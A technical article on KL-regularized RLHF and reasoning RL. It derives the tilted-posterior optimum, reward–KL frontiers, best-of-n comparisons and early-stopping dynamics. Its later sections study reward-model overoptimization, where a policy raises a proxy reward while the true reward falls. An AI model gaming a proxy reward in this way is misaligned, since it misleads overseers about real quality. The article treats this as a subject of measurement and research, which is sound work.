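# How RLHF and reasoning RL depart from the KL-regularized optimum

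## The posterior that KL-regularized training aims at

In the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then fine-tune an already trained language model to write responses that the reward model scores higher. Reasoning models go through a similar stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker compares the final answer with a known solution and returns a reward of 1 or 0.

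In both variants, the training objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, the optimization problem has an exact closed-form solution, which the algorithms in common use only approximate. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) found that two of these algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), fell well below the highest reward achievable at a given distance from the starting model on safety and summarization tasks.

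### The objective

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning this distribution is the policy, written π(y|x), and it is what training changes. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood when reinforcement learning began. The reward r(x, y) is the number that the reward model or the checker returns. The usual measure of how far the policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

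$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

This is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over responses from the policy. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It equals zero only when the two distributions agree, and the order of the arguments matters: averaging over the reference model's responses gives a different quantity. The objective subtracts this divergence from the expected reward:

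$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence.

There are two standard reasons for the KL penalty. First, a learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy close to such text. Second, even with a perfect reward, the policy that maximizes expected reward alone would give the single highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

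Suppose the model can respond to some prompt in only three ways. The reference model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.80 (reward 0), a common correct answer with probability 0.15 (reward 1) and a rare correct answer with probability 0.05 (reward 1). Let β be 0.5. If the policy stays identical to the reference model, its expected reward is 0.20 and its KL penalty is 0, so J is 0.20. If the policy always gives the common correct answer, its expected reward is 1, but its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.15) = 1.90 nats. The penalty is then 0.5 × 1.90 = 0.95, so J is 0.05, which is lower than with no training even though the policy is always correct.

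### The tilted posterior and the gap identity

The policy that maximizes J multiplies each reference probability by an exponential function of the reward and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Names for this distribution in the literature include Gibbs posterior, tilted distribution and energy-based model. The term "tilted posterior" refers to both the exponential tilt and the Bayesian meaning explained below.

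In the example, e raised to the power 1/0.5 is 7.39. The wrong answer keeps its weight of 0.80, while the two correct answers grow to 1.11 and 0.37. Z is the sum, 2.28, and dividing by it gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.49 and 0.16. Accuracy rises from 20% to 65%. The common correct answer is three times as probable as the rare one both before and after the tilt, because both have the same reward and so the same multiplier.

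A two-line calculation proves that nothing does better. Write out the divergence between any policy π and the tilted posterior, then multiply by β and rearrange:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]+\log Z$$

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, J has exactly one maximizer, $\pi^*$, and its maximum value is β log Z. For the three-answer prompt, that maximum is 0.41. The untrained model has J = 0.20, which is 0.21 lower. This difference is 0.5 times the model's divergence of 0.42 nats from the posterior.

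The proof requires a positive β and a reward with an upper bound. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Fan also cautions that PPO-style and GRPO-style methods optimize surrogates that approximate J, and these surrogates may have a different maximizer.

The gap identity holds for every policy, whatever algorithm produced it, even when the network cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, among the policies a given network can represent, the one with the highest J is therefore the one with the smallest KL(π‖$\pi^*$). Maximizing the penalized reward is thus the same task as imitating $\pi^*$.

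Adding a constant to every reward leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which Z cancels. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, because $\pi^*$ depends on the two only through their ratio, as Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. Readers therefore can't learn much about a run's $\pi^*$ from β unless they also know the scale of the reward.

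### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of some evidence and normalizes the result into a posterior. The tilted posterior has exactly this form. Korbak and colleagues take the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and treat RL with a KL penalty as a way to approximate the posterior.

One derivation treats the evidence as an event by introducing a yes-or-no variable for whether a response is optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. This requires rewards of zero or below, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The derivation also sets β to 1, whereas *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) keeps β in the formula and shifts the reward so that its maximum is zero. The shift doesn't change the posterior, because the constant cancels when the posterior is normalized.

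For the three-answer prompt, the shifted rewards are −1, 0 and 0, so a correct answer counts as optimal with probability 1 and a wrong one with probability $e^{-2}$, about 0.14. One could sample from the posterior without any training by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping every correct one and 14% of the wrong ones. About 31% of the draws would be kept, with the three answers in proportions 0.35, 0.49 and 0.16. Raising β increases the share of wrong answers kept, from under 2% at β = 0.25 to 37% at β = 1.

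Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that fine-tuning involves two separate problems. Modelling is choosing a target distribution that expresses the desired behaviour, and inference is getting a network to sample from that target. A run can go wrong at either stage. The two are easy to confuse in practice because a change meant to stabilize training, such as a new way of normalizing the reward, may also change the target distribution.

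The Bayesian language has limits because the developer picks the exponential form of the likelihood and the value of β, whereas in ordinary statistics the likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose. Fan therefore describes a generalized Bayes update with a pseudo-likelihood, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective offers little help in choosing hyperparameters. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes the evidence as evidence about human preferences, which is a looser claim than that a response "is optimal". The posterior is ideal only in the sense that it optimizes the objective, so it may not be a good model. Errors in the reward model carry over to the posterior, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the resulting loss in true reward grows with the size of the errors and with 1/β.

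### What happens as β shrinks

Lowering β makes divergence cheaper and the tilt steeper. For the three-answer prompt the posteriors are:

| β | Wrong answer | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (β → ∞) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Limit β → 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last row is the reference model conditioned on being correct. Dymetman calls it the filtered model and proves that the tilted posteriors converge to it as β goes to zero. He also shows that it is the closest distribution to the reference model in KL divergence among those that give only correct answers. When many responses tie for the highest reward, as the correct ones do with a 0/1 reward, the limit keeps their relative probabilities under the reference model. The limit would be a policy that always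 gives the same response only if a single response had the highest reward.

Without the KL penalty (β = 0), a policy that always gives the rare correct answer, one that always gives the common one, and the filtered model all score 1, so the objective doesn't distinguish between them. Some recent recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty, and the mixture of correct answers they end up with comes from the details of the optimizer.

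Even with a small positive β, this limit holds only if the network can represent the posterior. Suppose a network can only choose between two policies. Policy A gives the three answers probabilities of 0.05, 0.71 and 0.24, so it is 95% accurate and keeps the 3 to 1 ratio. Policy B gives 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, so it is 99% accurate but has nearly lost the rare answer. At β = 0.5, A has the higher J (0.28 against 0.10). Below β = 0.09, B has the higher J, because its four extra points of accuracy outweigh its extra 0.44 nats of divergence. Dymetman argues that this is why lowering β in practice tends to produce policies that repeat a few correct answers instead of approaching the filtered model. His toy autoregressive model shows that this can happen, but how much of the loss of diversity in large models it explains is still an open question.

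### Wrong temperature and wrong shape

The gap identity gives the total shortfall of a policy, β KL(π‖$\pi^*$), but two quite different policies can have the same shortfall. The earlier target at β = 0.5, for example, is 0.35, 0.49 and 0.16.

One policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. It is the tilted posterior for β = 1, so it has the right shape but the wrong temperature (β acts like temperature in physics, and a higher value means a weaker tilt). Its J is 0.35, against a maximum of 0.41. Another policy gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.63 and 0.02. It has the same accuracy as the target, 65%, and its J is also 0.35. But it makes the common correct answer more than thirty times as probable as the rare one, and no value of β produces that ratio, so it has the wrong shape. Ten draws from the target include the rare answer at least once about 83% of the time, compared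 with about 18% for this policy.

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ yields a test that works for any reward:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

The log-ratios of a tilted posterior, plotted against reward, lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. A policy at the wrong temperature also gives a straight line, but with a different slope, and the β that matches this slope is the policy's effective temperature. If the policy has the wrong shape, the points do not lie on a single line. For example, the misshapen policy above has log-ratios of 1.44 and −0.92 for two answers with the same reward.

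With a 0/1 reward, and provided that the correct answers have kept their proportions, accuracy alone is enough to recover the effective temperature. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ and p are the accuracies before and after training, an equation that Matrenok and colleagues derive reduces, in the ordinary case, to

$$\frac{1}{\beta}=\log\frac{p\,(1-p_{\text{ref}})}{p_{\text{ref}}\,(1-p)}$$

A policy that went from 20% to 90% accuracy on the example prompt would have an effective temperature of 0.28, whatever β its developers had set. The effective temperature can also differ from prompt to prompt. Matrenok and colleagues study training a policy to raise the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They find that the optimum on each prompt is a tilted posterior, and that the tilt is weaker where the reference model already does well. With k = 4 and β = 0.5, the policy would reach 46% accuracy on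 the example prompt, which corresponds to an effective temperature of 0.81.

Several ordinary parts of training change the temperature. Rescaling the reward does so directly, and stopping early does so in an idealized case. Tan and Hong (2025) show in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that exact natural-gradient ascent, which measures its steps by the change in the distribution, passes only through tilted posteriors on its way to the target. Training to the optimum k times, each time with the latest policy as the new reference model, ends at β/k, by the asymptotic argument in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Training distorts the posterior's shape when it treats equally rewarded responses unequally, for instance by never sampling some of them. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025)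 reports that PPO and GRPO concentrate on a narrow region of the target. The KL estimator can also distort the shape. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that a popular low-variance estimator leads training to minimize the divergence in the opposite direction, which replaces the exponential with another function of the reward. With two reward levels, this only changes the temperature, because an exponential can fit both points, but with graded rewards the result matches no temperature.

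## The best achievable trade-off between reward and KL

Training with several values of β, or saving checkpoints during one run, produces a set of policies, each with an expected reward and a KL divergence from the reference model. Judging these trade-offs requires comparing them with the optimal frontier, which gives the highest expected reward any policy can reach at each KL. The tilted posteriors trace this frontier as β varies.

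### Why the posteriors form the frontier

Let K be the KL divergence of the tilted posterior for some β, and take any other policy whose divergence is K or less. The posterior has the highest penalized reward, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\beta K$$

The other policy's KL penalty is no larger than the posterior's, so its expected reward can't be higher. As β falls from infinity toward zero, K rises from zero, and each posterior has the highest expected reward possible at its own K. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) fixes a KL budget instead of β. The best policy within that budget is again a tilted posterior, and its temperature is the Lagrange multiplier that makes the policy's KL equal the budget.

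The slope of the frontier at each point is β. The objective subtracts β for each nat of KL, so at the optimum, reward must increase with KL at a rate of exactly β per nat. The curve is therefore steep at first and flattens as β shrinks. For the three-answer prompt from the previous section (reference probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, with rewards of 0, 1 and 1), the curve starts at 20% accuracy and zero KL and ends at 100% accuracy and log 5 = 1.61 nats. Additional KL beyond that doesn't increase reward.

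The previous section's misshapen policy, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.63 and 0.02, lies below this curve. It is 65% accurate at a KL of 0.60 nats. The frontier reaches 65% at 0.48 nats, so the policy has an excess KL of 0.12 nats, the amount beyond what its reward requires. The gap can also be measured as lost reward, because the frontier reaches 71% accuracy at 0.60 nats. The earlier policy with the right shape but the wrong temperature lies exactly on the frontier, so distance below the frontier measures only error in shape.

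### The reward gain in closed form

In May 2026 Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Apple, derived an exact expression for the height of the frontier. They start from the fact that the log-ratio of posterior to reference is r/β − log Z. Averaging this equation over the posterior's responses gives one KL divergence, and averaging it over the reference model's responses gives minus the divergence in the opposite direction. Subtracting the two removes log Z:

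$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the example at β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.474 and 0.423. Half their sum is 0.449, which equals the rise in accuracy from 20% to 65%.

The identity needs no assumption about the distribution of rewards, but it can't yet forecast anything, because both divergences involve a posterior that nobody has trained. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference model:

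$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r,w),\qquad w=\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here w is the factor by which the posterior multiplies a response's probability. It is 3.24 for the two correct answers and 0.44 for the wrong one, and its average under the reference model is 1. The covariance is the average of r × w (0.649) minus the average reward (0.20). We can compute both averages from only the reference model and the reward.

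### Estimating the frontier before training

Replacing these averages with sample averages gives an estimator. Suppose β is 0.5 and ten draws from the reference model on the example prompt contain eight wrong answers and two correct ones.

1. Score the draws and average the rewards: 0.20.
2. Average $e^{r/\beta}$ over the draws, which estimates Z: 2.28.
3. Average $r\,e^{r/\beta}$ over the draws: 1.48.
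4. Divide 1.48 by 2.28 to get the posterior's expected reward, 0.65, and subtract 0.20 to get the gain, 0.45.
5. Divide 0.65 by β and subtract log 2.28 to get the posterior's KL: 1.30 − 0.82 = 0.47 nats (before rounding).

Repeating steps 2 to 5 with other values of β traces the whole curve from the same ten draws. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this with 10,000 draws per prompt and β between 0.01 and 10. Their curves from 1,000 and 10,000 draws nearly coincided over most of the KL range, but those from 10 or 100 draws were too low and stopped too early.

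The estimator fails when β is small and the KL is large. The exponential then gives almost all the weight to the few highest-scoring draws, so the estimate depends on whether the sample happened to contain them. Even on the easy example prompt, ten draws are all wrong 11% of the time, and the estimator then returns a gain of zero at every β. Its KL estimate also can't exceed log n for n draws, because putting all the weight on one draw gives a KL of log n nats. For 10,000 draws this limit is 9.21, and the frontier that Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated on their safety task stops at 9.14. If the reference model produces an excellent response once in a million draws, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly miss it, even if the true posterior concentrates on it. An estimated frontier that is too low makes trained policies look closer to the optimum than they are.

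### The square-root approximation

Researchers used a simpler rule before this. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* is the short name of a 2022 paper on Anthropic's early assistants, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL during RLHF. It explained this with a series expansion for small policy changes, and the covariance formula yields the same result. When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, w is approximately 1 + (r − μ)/β, where μ is the average reward. The gain is then Var(r)/β, with the variance taken under the reference model. The two halves of the Jeffreys divergence are nearly equal for a small tilt, so the KL is about Var(r)/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

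$$\text{gain}\approx\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

In the example, the variance of the reward is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

| β | KL (nats) | Exact gain | Square-root approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.205 | 0.187 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.449 | 0.390 |
| 0.25 | 1.266 | 0.732 | 0.636 |
| Limit β → 0 | 1.609 | 0.800 | 0.718 |

The approximation is too low here because the variance grows as accuracy approaches 50%, while the formula uses the reference model's variance throughout. The approximation is too high on a prompt that the reference model answers correctly 80% of the time. The frontier there ends at 0.22 nats with a gain of 0.20, and the formula gives 0.27.

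The 2022 paper also suggested that the square-root line might be an upper bound. Mroueh proved a version of this for sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance σ². The bound is σ√(2 KL), where σ² can be larger than the reward's actual variance. Any reward between 0 and 1 qualifies with σ² = 1/4, which gives a bound of 0.49 at 0.474 nats, above the exact value of 0.449. Using the actual variance for σ² doesn't give a valid bound, as the table shows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof for normally distributed rewards. An entropy inequality limits the gain to KL/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2 KL).

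If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed, tilting raises their mean by σ²/β with a KL of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the posterior attains the earlier square-root bound exactly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore go too far when they call that bound non-achievable and present their Jeffreys formula as disproving the square-root scaling. The two formulas agree in the normal case, but the Jeffreys formula is also exact for every other distribution, including rewards with heavier tails, for which the gain can exceed any square-root curve.

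### Why best-of-n comes close

Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It involves no training, so it might seem an odd rival to a trained policy, but it also reweights the reference distribution toward high rewards. Suppose no two responses have the same reward, and let u be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score below a given one. Best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$. Its KL is the average logarithm of this factor, and since log u averages −1/n over the selected responses,

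$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a KL of 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 8.21 for n = 10,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, the policy approaches always giving the good output, so its KL never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat. Published best-of-n curves that rely on the formula overstate the method's KL, so the real trade-off is at least as good as the reported one.

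With a 0/1 reward, best-of-n lies exactly on the frontier if it breaks ties at random. On the example prompt with n = 4, at least one draw is correct 59% of the time, and a selected correct answer is the common one three times out of four, as under the reference model. The resulting distribution is the tilted posterior for β = 0.57, and its KL is 0.36 nats. Using the formula's value of 0.64 nats would wrongly suggest an excess KL of 0.27 nats.

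With graded rewards, best-of-n matches the tilted posterior only approximately, because it uses only the ranking of the draws, while the posterior also depends on how much their rewards differ. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, avoid this difference by replacing expected reward with win rate, the probability that a response scores at least as high as one from the reference model. The optimal policy then multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of u. Assuming continuous rewards, they found that best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n+1), which is never more than one percentage point below the optimum at the same KL. The gap is largest at n = 2.

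*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to constant or logarithmic factors, but notes that it is statistically suboptimal for expected reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, for models without memory and rewards that add up over tokens, best-of-n approaches the KL-constrained optimum as response length and the number of draws grow.

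Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how closely best-of-n matches the frontier on real models without these assumptions, for n up to 10,000. Best-of-n reached a maximum gain of 2.722 on the safety task, against 2.764 for the estimated frontier, and 0.385 against 0.387 on summarization. At high KL, some of this agreement follows from how the frontier is estimated. The estimate is a weighted average of 10,000 scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them, which is also the score that best-of-10,000 returns. The match at moderate KL is stronger evidence because the estimator has converged there.

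### Excess KL when rewards are 0 or 1

With a 0/1 reward, the KL separates into a part that changes accuracy and parts that don't. A response's probability is the probability of its group (correct or wrong) times its probability within that group. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is the chain rule for KL divergence. With accuracies $p_{\text{ref}}$ and p before and after training,

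$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}}_{\text{success rate}}+\underbrace{p\,D_{\text{correct}}+(1-p)\,D_{\text{wrong}}}_{\text{rearrangement}}$$

$D_{\text{correct}}$ is the divergence between the policy and the reference model among correct answers only, and $D_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same divergence among wrong answers. A tilted posterior keeps the reference model's proportions within each group, so both of its rearrangement terms are zero. The success-rate term is therefore the frontier, the minimum KL needed to reach an accuracy of p, and the rearrangement terms are the excess KL.

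Of the misshapen policy's 0.60 nats of KL, 0.48 come from raising accuracy and 0.12 from rearranging the correct answers. A policy that always gives the common correct answer has a KL of 1.90 nats, with 1.61 from reaching perfect accuracy and 0.29 from dropping the rare correct answer. Rearranging the wrong answers can also add KL. Suppose the wrong answer has two equally likely wordings under the reference model, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05. This shift adds 0.10 nats without raising accuracy.

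The success-rate term never exceeds log(1/$p_{\text{ref}}$). Even for a prompt that the reference model solves once in 100 attempts, a perfectly accurate policy needs only 4.6 nats of KL over the whole response. If a policy's responses to that prompt differ from the reference by 50 nats in total, at least 45 of them are excess KL from changes in wording, length, format or the choice among methods. Users may welcome some of these changes, such as shorter solutions, but they add to the KL penalty without increasing the reward.

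### Why measured curves are hard to compare

Researchers build reward–KL curves by plotting either checkpoints from one run or the final policies of runs with different β. Only the final policies of runs that converge are guaranteed to lie on the frontier. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the checkpoints of standard RLHF traced a hook because the KL overshot and then shrank. In a sweep over β, every point comes from a separate noisy run. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plotted such a sweep and found that reward didn't rise steadily with KL, which it attributed to statistical noise. Developers may also adjust β during a run to hold the KL near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) points out, so a single reported β may describe neither kind of curve.

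Response length affects the KL axis because the KL of a whole response is the sum of its per-token divergences, though some papers report the average per token instead. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a KL of 1 nat and a 1,000-token answer has a KL of 10. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that their estimated KL did not reflect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and found that adding a length correction to the training objective moved the curve of win rate against KL.

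KL averaged over prompts doesn't show how a policy distributes it among them. For a given average KL, the optimal policy uses the same β on every prompt, so its KL differs between prompts. At β = 0.5, its KL is 0.47 nats on a prompt with 20% reference accuracy and 0.12 on one with 80%. A method with equal KL on both prompts could lie on each prompt's own frontier and still fall below the averaged frontier.

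The KL measurement is noisy because it comes from a finite sample of an enormous set of responses. Gui and colleagues warn that a policy trained against such an estimate can exploit its errors. The direction of the error matters when a paper compares methods using different estimators, such as a sampled KL for PPO and the formula for best-of-n.

The reward on the vertical axis may be the learned score that training optimizes (the proxy reward) or the true preference score it stands in for (the gold reward). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reported that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The covariance formula covers this case if r is the gold reward and w comes from the proxy. Suppose a faulty checker wrongly accepts the rare answer in the example. At β = 0.5 the measured gain is still 0.45, but the true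 gain is 0.34, and a policy trained with a sound checker could have gained 0.42 at the same KL.

Aouad and colleagues add a limit from the amount of preference data. In their model, rewards are normally distributed and annotators compare M pairs of responses, and the gold gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

where q is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, extra divergence can raise the proxy reward without raising this ceiling. They tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variance in their measurements.

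## Stopping training before the optimum

A converged run should end on the optimal frontier. A run that stops earlier ends at some other policy, and whether that policy is also on the frontier depends on the path training takes. In one idealized case, we can calculate the whole path, and it stays on the frontier.

### The ideal path

That case is exact natural-gradient ascent, which, as Tan and Hong showed, passes only through tilted posteriors. With very small steps and full control over every response's probability, each log-probability rises at a rate equal to the response's penalized reward minus the average penalized reward:

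$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(y|x)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-(\text{average over }\pi_t)$$

Here t is the total step size so far. Suppose that the policy at time t equals the reference model times $e^{s r}$, normalized, for some number s. Its log-ratio is then s·r plus a constant, so the right side is (1 − βs)·r plus a constant, while the left side is ds/dt times r plus a constant. The two sides agree when ds/dt = 1 − βs. Starting from s = 0, the solution is

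$$\pi_t(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{s\,r(x,y)},\qquad s=\frac{1-e^{-\beta t}}{\beta}$$

A run that stops at time t has an effective temperature of 1/s, which falls from infinity toward β as t increases. With no penalty, s equals t.

Domingo-Enrich and Pooladian (2023), in *An Explicit Expansion of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence along its Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow*, prove more generally that for any starting distribution and any target, the flow at time t is a geometric average of the two, with weight 1 − $e^{-t}$ on the target. The formula above follows by replacing t with βt, because, by the gap identity, J equals a constant minus β times the divergence from the target.

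The table below shows the path on the three-answer prompt with β = 0.5. The last column gives the accuracy of a run without a penalty.

| Stopping time t | Effective temperature | Accuracy | KL (nats) | Accuracy with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 35% | 0.06 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 47% | 0.18 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 58% | 0.36 | 93% |
| 8 | 0.51 | 64% | 0.46 | 99.9% |
| No limit | 0.50 | 65% | 0.47 | 100% |

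A run that stops at t = 2 reaches 47% accuracy instead of 65%, but its KL is the minimum needed for 47%. An unpenalized run that stops at t = 1/β has the same policy as a fully converged run with penalty β, so stopping at t = 2 matches converging with β = 0.5. The final policy depends on β and t only through s, so nobody could tell from the policy alone whether it came from a penalty or an early stop.

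The penalized reward J is a poor measure of how much training remains. At t = 2 the policy has closed 84% of the gap in J but only 60% of the gap in accuracy, because J is flat near its maximum. Domingo-Enrich and Pooladian show that the divergence from the target eventually shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2t}$, or $e^{-2\beta t}$ in the units used here. The time to converge therefore scales as 1/β, so a run with β = 0.001 needs about 500 times as long as one with β = 0.5.

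### Why a neural network leaves the path

The exact flow adjusts the probability of every possible response separately. Domingo-Enrich and Pooladian point out that simulating it requires dividing the whole space into a grid, which is feasible only in low dimensions. Language model training instead updates parameters shared across all responses, using a limited number of sampled responses.

Ordinary gradient ascent leaves the path even with perfect sampling. If each of the three answers has its own logit (the number a softmax turns into a probability) and training has no penalty, each logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its reward advantage. Natural-gradient ascent cancels the probability factor, but ordinary ascent keeps it, so the common correct answer's logit initially rises three times as fast as the rare one's.

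When accuracy reaches 65%, the probabilities are 0.35, 0.56 and 0.09, compared with 0.35, 0.49 and 0.16 under the posterior. The ratio between the two correct answers has doubled from 3:1 to about 6:1, and it reaches about 17:1 at 95% accuracy. If β is positive, further training would eventually bring the ratio back to 3:1, because J has only one maximizer, but stopping early leaves the distortion in place.

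*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) derives two gradient rules that both lead to the tilted posterior but have different learning dynamics. It also describes a case in which more training doesn't help. Ordinary KL-regularized policy gradient failed to converge to the posterior, even in a small tabular problem, when the responses came from the reference model instead of the current policy.

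Sharing parameters across prompts also moves training away from the optimum. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models a policy as one mixture of solution strategies used for every prompt. Under natural-gradient training with a 0/1 reward, the tilt then depends on each strategy's average success over all prompts. A strategy with below-average success loses probability on every prompt, including the few where it works best. Some guarantees still hold when the policy isn't fully flexible. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves fast convergence for a version of natural policy gradient with log-linear policies. But large language models aren't log-linear in their parameters, and PPO's clipping and normalization move training further from the natural gradient.

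### The overoptimization experiments of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, OpenAI, October 2022) measured how far a policy can train against an imperfect reward before the true reward falls. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so Gao and his colleagues replaced human annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They held out 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

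The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The team optimized them against each proxy with either PPO or best-of-n. The KL coefficient was zero in all but one PPO experiment, so the length of training alone determined how far the policy moved.

The proxy reward kept rising with KL, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold gain with two formulas:

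$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

In both formulas, a describes the initial gain and b the later damage, and their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and the RL formula at d = $e^{a/b-1}$. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the formula still fitted in a later test at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The paper notes that the RL formula may not hold near zero KL, where its slope is infinite.

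Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimization. For RL, one value of the coefficient a fitted every proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

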